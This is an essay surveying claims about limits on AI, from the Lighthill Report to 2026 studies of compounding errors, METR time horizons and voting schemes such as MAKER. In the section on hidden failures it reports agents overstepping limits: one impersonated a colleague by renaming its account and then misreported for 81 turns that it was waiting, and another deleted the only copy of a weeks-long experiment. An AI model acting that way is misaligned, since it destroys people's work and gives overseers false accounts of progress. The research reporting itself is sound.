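In 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill surveyed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He blamed many of the field's disappointments on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as a problem gets larger. His survey opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which badly damaged British academics' confidence in AI for almost a decade.

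In chess, for example, a typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead ten moves, five for each player, leads to about 2.8 million billion positions. A computer a thousand times as fast could look only about two moves further ahead in the same time.

Lighthill concluded that programs succeeded only when programmers supplied a great deal of knowledge about a narrow subject. Chess programs had reached the standard of an experienced amateur, and their skill came mostly from people's judgements about what makes a position good. He said that recognising handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach". He also reported a widely held view that nobody in the 20th century would develop a general system able to learn and use a large body of knowledge.

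McCarthy (1974), in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had developed many ways to reduce it. One, alpha-beta pruning, stops examining a chess move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than an alternative, and it still chooses the same move as a full search. In the best case, a program looking ten moves ahead examines only about 105 million final positions. At a million positions a second, that takes less than two minutes, while a full search would take 87 years.

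The number of positions still grows exponentially, but learning reduced the problem much further. Lighthill had written that researchers did not then consider learning programs applicable to computer chess. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules, without the human judgements that Lighthill thought necessary, and played against itself to learn which positions were good and which moves were worth examining. Within hours it was stronger than one of the best conventional programs, although it examined only about a thousandth as many positions per second.

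Searching every possible game of chess is still impractical. AlphaZero searches only a tiny fraction of the possible games, so it may occasionally make a mistake. The combinatorial explosion Lighthill identified is a real obstacle to perfect play, but playing better than any person turned out to be much easier.

Only some of his forecasts were right. Neural networks were reading handwritten cheques by the 1990s, but he was right that nobody would build a general system before 2000. He did not claim that one was impossible, and he refused to speculate beyond the end of the century. By late 2026, language models built with one general method of learning could converse, translate, write long programs, and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

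### Minds as complex systems

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers cannot acquire human-like intelligence because they have no body, childhood or culture. This objection has little to do with errors or the number of combinations. Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, largely agrees with Dreyfus, but cites a reply by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who thought the argument applied only to rule-based logical systems without learning. Dreyfus was mostly right about those systems. Language models also lack bodies and childhoods, but they learn from what people have written, which has been enough for much intellectual work.

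A later argument in the same tradition relies on mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, claim that a machine with human-level general intelligence is mathematically impossible. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. When the book came out in August 2022, the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* summarised its prediction as "not by 2025, not ever". In simplified form, the argument runs:

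1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. Therefore human-level artificial intelligence is impossible.

Step 3 is partly true. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the useful forecast by only about 20 days. Predicting exactly what a particular brain will do may be harder still.

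But step 2 requires more than a working machine needs. A climate simulation can produce realistic storms without predicting the date of a real one. Similarly, a machine can give a sensible reply to a question without predicting what any particular person would have said.

Step 1 is even weaker. Engineers who build language models do not start with a model of the brain. They choose a network and a measure of success, and training adjusts the network until it performs well. Evolution also produced brains without a mathematical model. Landgrebe and Smith do consider other ways to reach human-level intelligence, but they reject them. They accept that brains obey the laws of physics, so they are not claiming that intelligence needs anything beyond physics.

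Landgrebe and Smith compare their conclusion to the impossibility of perpetual motion. Physicists can calculate how much energy goes into a machine and show that no more can come out. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable measure of complexity, and so no threshold above which a machine cannot reproduce a system's abilities. They argue that modelling complex systems would require a discovery more far-reaching than calculus, and that nobody has proposed a way to do it. That may be true of present mathematics, but it matters only if step 1 is true.

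The book also has a section arguing that conversation machines are "doomed to fail". In a comment printed at the front, the philosopher Ernie Lepore wrote that AI applies patterns from old dialogues to new ones, but every dialogue is different, so "The old patterns never work." ChatGPT appeared about three months later. Language models have since held useful conversations on a wide range of subjects, using patterns learned from old text.

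In their second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the core argument and extended it to language models. The success of these models is strong evidence against the claim that useful conversation requires a predictive model of the people taking part. Landgrebe and Smith can still argue that language models fall short of general human intelligence, or misjudge details such as how long to pause in a conversation.

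### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Language models sometimes produce confident false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved that no language model can avoid them in every possible world. Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

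The proof lists all the models in some set and all the questions anyone could ask them. It defines the correct answers so that each model gets at least one question wrong. The table shows this for three models and three yes-or-no questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Model 3 | no | no | yes |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

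The correct answer to question 1 is the opposite of model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 is the opposite of model 2's, and so on. More training does not help, because the list can include every model at every stage of its training. If questions can have many possible answers, the proof can also make each model wrong infinitely often. The correct answer to question 100, for example, is then one that none of the first 100 models gives. Model 7 is therefore wrong about question 7 and every question after it.

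The theorem assumes that every question has exactly one correct answer and that every model is a computable function, meaning that a program could calculate its output. It also allows the truth to be any computable function, including one designed to contradict the models. These assumptions cover calculators and chess programs as well as language models, and people too if a computer could in principle simulate a brain. Answering "I don't know" also counts as a hallucination, because it differs from the correct answer.

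Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, concludes from the theorem that models need outside help, such as document searches. Searches reduce errors in practice, but a language model connected to a searchable database is also a computable function, so the theorem applies to the combined system too.

The theorem does not show how often a model will be wrong about questions people actually ask. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, proved that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination as small as a designer wants. Suppose the million most common questions make up 99.99% of those people ask, and a model answers them all correctly. It could be wrong about infinitely many others and still make an error only once in 10,000 questions.

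### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Tauman Kalai and three colleagues, proves a more practical theorem relating a language model's invalid answers to its errors in judging whether answers are valid. A language model gives every possible answer a probability, so it can be used as a judge by counting answers above some cutoff as valid. By the theorem, the model's rate of invalid answers is at least about twice this judge's error rate if wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities match its training text fairly well.

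Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are especially hard to judge. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theorem predicts that a model without further training will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once helps estimate how many never appear.

Later training could teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argued that most tests reward guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, guessing raises its expected score from 60 to 64 but produces 36 false answers on average. If each false answer instead loses three points, guessing lowers the expected score to −44. Under that rule, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident.

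This result explains a common fault, hallucination, and suggests a remedy. Kalai and colleagues stressed that hallucination is not inevitable, because a system can answer the questions it knows and abstain from the rest. A system that abstains too often will not be much use, but people also have to say "I don't know" to many questions.

### Limited computation

Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka based their argument in *Hallucination Stations* (2025) on the limited amount of computation a language model does for each token it produces. With a prompt of N tokens, the number of operations grows roughly with N². A standard theorem in computer science shows that some problems require more steps than any such limit allows. A model that has to answer one of these problems at once will sometimes be wrong. It may also be unable to check another system's answer, because checking can take just as long.

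For example, there are about 6 × 10^16 round trips through 20 cities. A model cannot compare them all while producing one token, so it cannot find the shortest route this way or confirm that somebody else has found it.

Longer reasoning raises the limit, because a model that writes down intermediate results can use them in later steps. A thousand tokens of reasoning allow roughly a thousand times as much computation as one token. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, with enough intermediate steps, an idealised language model can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Sikka and Sikka correctly objected that the amount of reasoning is still finite and too small for the hardest tasks, but people and ordinary computers also have finite time.

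Tools help even more, because a model can write a program that finds the shortest route through the 20 cities in about 420 million steps, which a computer can complete in seconds. The theorem about limited computation is correct, but it applies to a model that must answer without working anything out or using a computer, and few people could find the route under those conditions either.

### Which impossibility claims survive

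The fact that sceptics have often been wrong about technology is not a good reason to dismiss all these arguments. People remember failed predictions selectively, and sceptics who correctly predict that a machine will not work seldom become famous for it. Optimistic forecasts have failed too. Lighthill quoted scientists who thought machines might have all-purpose, human-scale intelligence in the 1980s and exceed human intelligence by 2000. McCarthy had bet £250 that chess programs would improve on amateur play by 1978, and he lost.

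Some impossibility claims have survived every attempt to get around them. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. His proof resembles the one about A and G. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences stopped examining designs for perpetual motion machines, and no one has built a working one since.

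The table compares these claims with the weaker ones and with the reliability argument.

| Claim | What it rules out | Support | Which designs it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting problem | A program that correctly decides whether any program stops | Proof | All programs |
| Perpetual motion | A machine that produces more energy than it uses | A well-tested physical law | All machines |
| Noise threshold | Reliable three-input formulas when every gate errs at least a sixth of the time | Proof | All such formulas |
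| Xu and colleagues | A model that is right about every question in every possible world | Proof | All computable models |
| Lucas | A machine that can do everything a mind can do | A theorem and a disputed assumption about people | Consistent machines |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Human-level general intelligence | The lack of predictive models of complex systems | Machines that emulate a brain |
| Reliability argument | Human-level performance | Accumulating errors | Machines that correct too few errors |

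The claims that survive have three things in common. Each states exactly what a machine would have to achieve, such as a certain output of energy or a correct answer for every program. Each is supported by a proof or a well-tested law that rules this out. And each covers every possible design for that kind of machine, so better engineering cannot avoid the limit.

Von Neumann's own work shows how easy it is to miss the third condition. In 1932 he published a proof that seemed to rule out hidden variables, unobserved properties that would determine the results of quantum measurements. Artemov recounts that physicists widely accepted it until 1966, when John Bell showed that it relied on an unjustified assumption. Grete Hermann had identified the problem much earlier. The proof was mathematically sound but did not cover every theory that von Neumann thought it did.

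Even the strongest impossibility results usually rule out only perfect performance. Klein and colleagues could verify an operating system's core despite the halting problem, because they needed a proof about one program, not a method for all programs. Similarly, engineers can make engines more efficient even though perpetual motion is impossible. A proof against human-level machines would have to set a limit on machine performance below what people already achieve.

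## Compounding errors in language models, 2022 to 2026

Language models became a new target for the accumulation version of the reliability argument because they write one token at a time and choose each token based on everything they have already written. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known case that their errors must accumulate.

### LeCun's argument

At every token, LeCun argued, there is some probability e that the model leaves the set of reasonable answers. If it can never get back, then after n tokens

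chance that the answer has gone wrong = 1 − (1 − e)^n

The probability of failure is one minus the success rate given in the first section for independent errors. If each token counts as a step and the error rate per token, e, is 1%, the probability of failure reaches about 50% after 69 tokens, or about 50 words.

In the 2024 interview published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun acknowledged that the argument assumes errors are independent, which he called "a very strong assumption". He also accepted that training can make e smaller. He thought companies could train a model to answer perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that the rest were too varied to cover. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he was still making the argument in September 2025.

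LeCun's argument was about a design that does not correct its errors, and he did not conclude that human-level machines are impossible. To avoid the problem, he wanted engineers to build a machine that would search for a good answer as a whole and only then put it into words. A separate network would score how well each candidate answer fitted the question. He acknowledged that language models could already do something similar by writing many answers and choosing the best, but he considered this very wasteful.

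Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but notes that it assumes the error rate e is the same at every token, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from one. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because a wrong token prevents a right answer only if nothing the model writes later can correct it. For example, a model that writes that 17 × 6 is 112, then checks the multiplication and changes the result to 102, can still give the right answer.

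The length of the answers that models get right also limits how large e can be. A model that writes a correct 10,000-token program half the time can make a fatal error on at most about one token in 14,000. Most tokens in such a program probably carry little risk, since many are predictable and others have several acceptable alternatives. If the program depends on only 100 real decisions, the model can get 0.7% of them wrong and still succeed half the time. Token count is therefore a poor measure of a task's difficulty, and researchers have mostly measured success against other units, such as steps or the time a person would need.

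### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation in California that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt over a hundred tasks. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task, or an estimate where it has no reliable times.
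2. An AI agent attempts every task six times, and software checks the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is its 80% time horizon.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people METR pays to do the tasks probably take longer than an experienced employee would, because they lack the background knowledge that comes from already working on a project.

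METR published its first results in March 2025. According to the summary in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), the best models then succeeded almost every time on tasks that took people less than about four minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks that took people more than about four hours. The 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Growth then sped up. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks. From those figures, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. By spring the best models could do so many of the tasks that METR had trouble measuring their horizons. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5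 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. That is still about tenfold a year, so the predicted slowdown had not arrived.

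### A half-life for agents

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of METR's results in 2025. He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate then halves with every additional stretch of a fixed length, as a radioactive substance decays, and this half-life is the agent's 50% time horizon, T:

success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t/T)

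This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. It counts only failures that ruin the task, so an agent may make mistakes and correct them. Ord found that it fitted the 2025 data well, and suggested that longer tasks contain more subtasks, and that failing any one of them can ruin the whole task. The table uses his model to convert time horizons into the chance of failing in one minute of human work. The horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and the one for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

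| Model | Released or measured | 50% time horizon | Chance of failure per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | 75% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 16% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 1.7% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 0.24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 0.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | about 16 hours | 0.07% |
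| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 40 hours | 0.03% |

The implied failure rate fell about 2,600-fold in four years, though the rows are only roughly comparable because METR changed its tasks during that time. LeCun was right that training cannot reduce e to zero, but e has kept falling.

Ord's model also predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks 32% as long as its 50% horizon, and 99% of the time on tasks only one seventieth as long. Some later measurements can be used to test these predictions. The Decoder gives Claude Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Claude Mythos Preview one of four hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in March 2026, agents inside OpenAI completed 23% of real research tasks of two to four hours without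 help, and 13% of those of four to eight hours. By October the figures were 46% and 35%.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests independence more directly. It divides long jobs into segments that use web services, then tests an agent on each segment alone and on chains in which later segments depend on earlier ones. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single segments, so if failures are independent, it should pass about 35% of 20-segment chains.

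| Measurement | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 80% horizon | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 80% horizon | 5.2 hours | 4 hours |
| OpenAI's agents, 4 to 8 hours, March | 5% | 13% |
| OpenAI's agents, 4 to 8 hours, October | 21% | 35% |
| GPT-5.5, chains of 20 segments | 35% | 73% |

The predictions for OpenAI are calculated as if the longer tasks were twice as long as the shorter ones. The model's predictions are far off in every row except the second. Claude Opus 4.5 was less reliable on short tasks than its 50% horizon implied, and the other agents did better on long tasks than their results on short tasks implied.

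Part of the gap for GPT-5.5 may come from the grading, which checks only a chain's final answer and the earlier results that later segments need. An agent can therefore pass a chain despite a mistake that would have failed a single segment. *APIFlow-Bench* also points to correlation between segments, since a model that handles the early ones well tends to handle the later ones well too.

METR's results for GPT-5 suggest why correlation is so strong. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would have given the same result six times out of six. Most of the uncertainty was therefore about which tasks GPT-5 could do, rather than whether it would make an error on a particular attempt. When tasks differ this much, the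 overall success rate drops quickly at first, as the difficult tasks fail, and then more slowly.

The shape of the curve matters most at high success rates. Ord's model gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 99% time horizon of about four minutes, while a METR-style curve drawn through the 50% and 80% horizons gives about seven seconds. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and the result would depend heavily on the method and on any faulty tasks.

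### Errors that lead to more errors

One version of LeCun's argument does not assume that errors are independent. A language model learns to continue text, and text that already contains mistakes is likely to contain more. One error might therefore make the next more likely, in which case the error rate e would rise during a task and a long answer would go wrong even sooner than the formula predicts.

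Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that matched words to whole numbers. On every turn, the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Many models were almost perfect at the start but became less accurate over later turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even when both started with near-perfect scores.

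The experimenters then rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. Models made more errors on later turns when this record contained more errors, and making the models larger did not remove the effect. But models that reasoned before answering did not show it. With reasoning, GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. The results show that errors caused the later decline, because the experimenters inserted them, and that a change in method can prevent it.

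In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), Rahman, Kim and colleagues looked for the same pattern in realistic work. They collected 2,518 runs by agents that fixed faults in software, carried out tasks in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. People marked the first wrong step in each run. The software and terminal runs had labels for every step, so the researchers could compare what followed a correct step with what followed a wrong one.

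| | Software | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Task solved despite a first mistake | 72% | 19% |

One wrong step made the next roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong, so errors were far from independent. Clustering leaves more runs without any errors, as in the first section's example of good and bad conditions. If the software rates stayed fixed throughout a run, the share of wrong steps would settle at about 5%. A run of average length, 28 steps, would then have a 43% chance of containing no wrong steps, compared with 25% if errors were equally common but independent.

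The figures do not prove that one error causes the next, because some tasks are harder than others. If agents erred on 1% of steps in nine tasks out of ten and on 40% of steps in the tenth, with independent errors within each task, a step would be wrong 33% of the time after an error and 3.5% of the time after a correct step, even though no error had caused another. Wang and colleagues, whose model of delayed recovery appears in the first section, raise the same concern about most studies of this kind. They cite one that avoids the problem by comparing repeated runs of the same model on the same task. When an agent departed from the usual sequence of tool calls, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. Together with the results from inserted errors, this is good evidence that mistakes spread, though the effect may be smaller than a factor of 11 to 14.

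Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends mainly on the feedback it gets. In 76% of cases, the software agents showed no sign in their reasoning of having noticed their first mistake, yet they usually solved the task. A failing test or an error message exposed the fault, and a passing test confirmed the repair. Terminal agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had less information to help them fix it. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern with all four programs they compared for running the agents. In the formula with correction, c therefore depends partly on the agent's surroundings, and an engineer can raise it by giving the same model better tests.

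Without such feedback, errors can stay hidden for a long time. In 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct when judged alone. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that the original error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs. The sample excluded successful runs, so the study cannot show how often agents recover.

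In their main example, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The agent could have caught the mistake by checking who had received the message.

Recovery is also harder once an agent has changed something outside its own records. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which agents lost the confirmation that an action had gone through, and trying again duplicated the action in 53% of trials. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unnecessary and unsafe actions in their sample, three-quarters of them irreversible. Some occurred in runs that counted as solved, so a success rate does not measure this kind of damage. One agent freed disk space by deleting the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks.

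Hardware faults often matter less than mistakes in the task. In another experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, researchers introduced random errors into models' stored weights during 4,300 agent runs. The agents often recovered and finished the task, though they used more resources to do so. A few faults caused meaningful mistakes in agents that otherwise behaved normally.

### What happens as tasks get longer

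In *Staying on Task*, Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) gave open-weight models long lists of simple tasks, such as adding a few numbers or sorting short codes, and asked for every result in order. As the combined length of the list and the answers grew from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000, accuracy fell by 62.8% on average. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, dropped from 91% of items correct to 55%.

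Independent errors do not explain these results either. If errors were independent, a model that got 55% of items right would complete a list of just 100 without a mistake less than once in 10^25 attempts. DeepSeek completed 17% of the longest lists without a mistake, and those lists contained hundreds or thousands of items. At that length, it got 96% of the arithmetic items right but only 26% of the items in tables, so its errors were concentrated in certain kinds of work.

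The models often carried out the right operation on the wrong item, for example by producing correctly sorted lists that did not match the codes in the question. Removing the line numbers reduced accuracy on sorting and look-up by about two-thirds, partly because skipping one line put every later answer in the wrong place. Willette and colleagues recommend numbering the items and dividing long jobs into smaller pieces. They tested the models with reasoning off or reduced and without tools, so the losses are probably larger than in ordinary use.

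Longer tasks can also be harder in ways that shorter ones are not. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks by adding steps that no agent could skip, and collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models. As tasks grew, planning mistakes and forgotten instructions became the main causes of failure. In one example, a simulated robot can reliably move one coloured cube but fails completely when a task needs three steps in a row. Something about combining the steps must be difficult in itself, because compounding cannot explain such a sudden drop. Even a robot that succeeded at only 80% of single steps would complete three in a row about half the time.

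*Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that agents' reliability fell more than proportionally as tasks got longer, and attributed this to positively correlated errors. In its formula, correlation makes failure exponentially more likely. That cannot be right if the average error rate per step, ε, stays the same, because the chance of at least one error in T steps is never more than T × ε, and positive correlation makes it smaller. A better explanation for the faster decline is that ε rises, either because agents get worse as a run goes on or because longer tasks contain harder steps.

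Very long runs often end either well or very badly. In Vending-Bench, agents manage a simulated vending-machine business in runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Chen and colleagues report that capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery or forgot an order, then fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to how full the model's memory was. Nobody can yet predict what triggers them, which is one reason Chen and colleagues treat independent compounding only as a baseline.

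### Does dependability keep pace?

Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues tested 14 models on two sets of agent tasks in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the source of the first section's four-part division of reliability. They ran the same tasks repeatedly and reworded the instructions. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

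This is consistent with the growth in time horizons. The reliability measures are meant to separate reliability from the average success rate, so an agent can fail much less often than its predecessor while its remaining failures are just as hard to predict.

*The Hot Mess of AI*, which Alexander Hägele and colleagues published in 2026, asks whether errors become more erratic as models grow and tasks lengthen. They ran models repeatedly on the same questions and divided the total error into two parts:

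error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains in the average of many attempts, and variance is how much the attempts differ. The measure of incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence of zero, while one whose answers scatter evenly around the right answer has an incoherence of 100%.

Incoherence rose as models spent longer reasoning or took more actions. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often no more coherent, and sometimes less. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as network size increased.

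Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model improves. If squared bias falls from 8 to 2 and variance falls from 4 to 3, total error drops from 12 to 5, but incoherence rises from 33% to 60%. The finding suggests that the errors larger models still make on hard problems will be more like accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but it does not show that larger models make more errors. Erratic errors are also easier to correct, since averaging several attempts reduces variance but not bias.

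### Two readings of the evidence

Sceptics point out that a 50% success rate is a low standard. Marcus argues that reliability is the main problem with these models, and that METR's best-known chart doesn't address it. He also says that nobody has measured horizons at 95% or 99%, and that much of the recent progress probably came from tools and checks around the models. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic because software can mark all of them, none involves dealing with other people or agents, and very few punish a single mistake. The last point matters most here, because an agent that can try again without penalty has a much higher c than one that sends a payment or an email.

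Results from real work support part of this criticism. Naam calculates that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, compared with four hours on METR's tasks. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for vague instructions and faulty tools. Some of the difference comes from how people estimate task length, since METR's testers are slower than an expert on familiar work, but Naam doubts that this explains all of it. Success rates also vary widely by type of work. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time when writing software for running finished models.

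Agents do worst where results are hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests from METR's November update. Models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These may be failures of judgement rather than accumulated errors, but in both cases the agent lacks the feedback that lets software agents correct their mistakes.

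The same gap between 50% and 80% can also support an optimistic view. METR finds that the two horizons grow at similar rates, and expects higher success rates to follow. If so, models will handle tasks of a given length at 80% success some time after they do so at 50%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was about an eleventh of the 50% horizon, a gap of three and a half doublings, or about a year at the current rate. By the same reasoning, a 99% success rate would come about two to three and a half years after a 50% one, depending on which of the two curves for Claude Opus 4.5 is more accurate. Naam accepts that a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings, but argues that success in real work is improving much more slowly than success on METR's tasks.

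OpenAI's figures give some support to each side. In October 2026, its agents still failed at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks. But they completed a larger share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that month than of two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could complete at March's modest success rate had more than doubled in seven months. A fixed floor under the error rate would eventually stop this growth. None of these measurements shows such a floor, but they provide little information about success rates above 80%, where it would be easiest to see.

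## Voting and checking in AI systems, 2025 and 2026

An engineer can make a long task more reliable without improving the language model that does it. One way is to run the model several times on each step and take a vote. Another is to test each result with a checker, a procedure that doesn't depend on how the model produced the answer. MAKER, built in 2025 by researchers mostly at Cognizant AI Lab, relies on voting and closely resembles von Neumann's 1948 scheme of three machines that compare results after every operation.

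### A million moves without an error

MAKER solved the twenty-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle from the first section, in which a player moves disks one at a time between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Leading models that wrote out the whole solution in one go had managed five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, but almost always failed on much larger versions. Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model that does not reason at length before answering. MAKER works as follows:

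1. It splits the task into single moves and makes a fresh call to the model for each one. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which goes into the next prompt.
2. It discards any reply that exceeds 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and asks again.
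3. It collects at least three replies for each move, and continues until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.

Fresh calls prevent the problem described in the previous section, where a record full of mistakes led models to make more. The error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew. Discarding long replies helped because the model's replies tended to be long when its reasoning went wrong. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

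To calculate how well voting works, Meyerson and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which all the wrong replies agree with one another. If each reply is right with probability p, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, then

chance that the vote is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p at 99.9%, a single reply per move would produce about 1,000 errors over the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes reduces this to about one error, with a 35% chance of none. A lead of three gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run. Even a model that got one move in ten wrong would have a 98% chance of a perfect run with a lead of eight. But if p is below one half in this worst case, voting makes the result worse.

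The cost is approximately

total cost = c × s × k / (v(2p − 1))

where c is the cost of one reply, s is the number of moves and v is the share of replies that MAKER keeps. With p at 99.9%, a lead of three and few discarded replies, this comes to about three replies per move. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a puzzle a thousand times as long would need a lead of four.

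Splitting the task into single moves keeps this cost down. If each reply had to contain 10,000 moves, nearly every reply would include a mistake, and few would match. The puzzle would then cost about 15,000 times as much, according to the full version of the formula.

MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. This is good evidence that a persistent error rate does not prevent a language model from completing a very long chain of dependent steps. However, the researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into steps, so the experiment tested only whether models could carry out a plan they were given. A short computer program can also solve the puzzle.

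The puzzle also suits voting unusually well. A single position contains all the information the next call needs, and two correct replies are identical, which is rarely true of two good paragraphs. Meyerson and colleagues consider it an open question whether some important problems cannot be divided this finely. They also tried a version in which agents divided the task themselves, and reported promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

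### Why a checker is stronger than a vote

Voting fails when the right answer is less common than some wrong one. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5% of its attempts and gives the same wrong answer in 30% of them. A hundred attempts will produce about five right answers and 30 copies of that wrong answer, so voting will almost certainly select the wrong answer, and more attempts make this even more likely.

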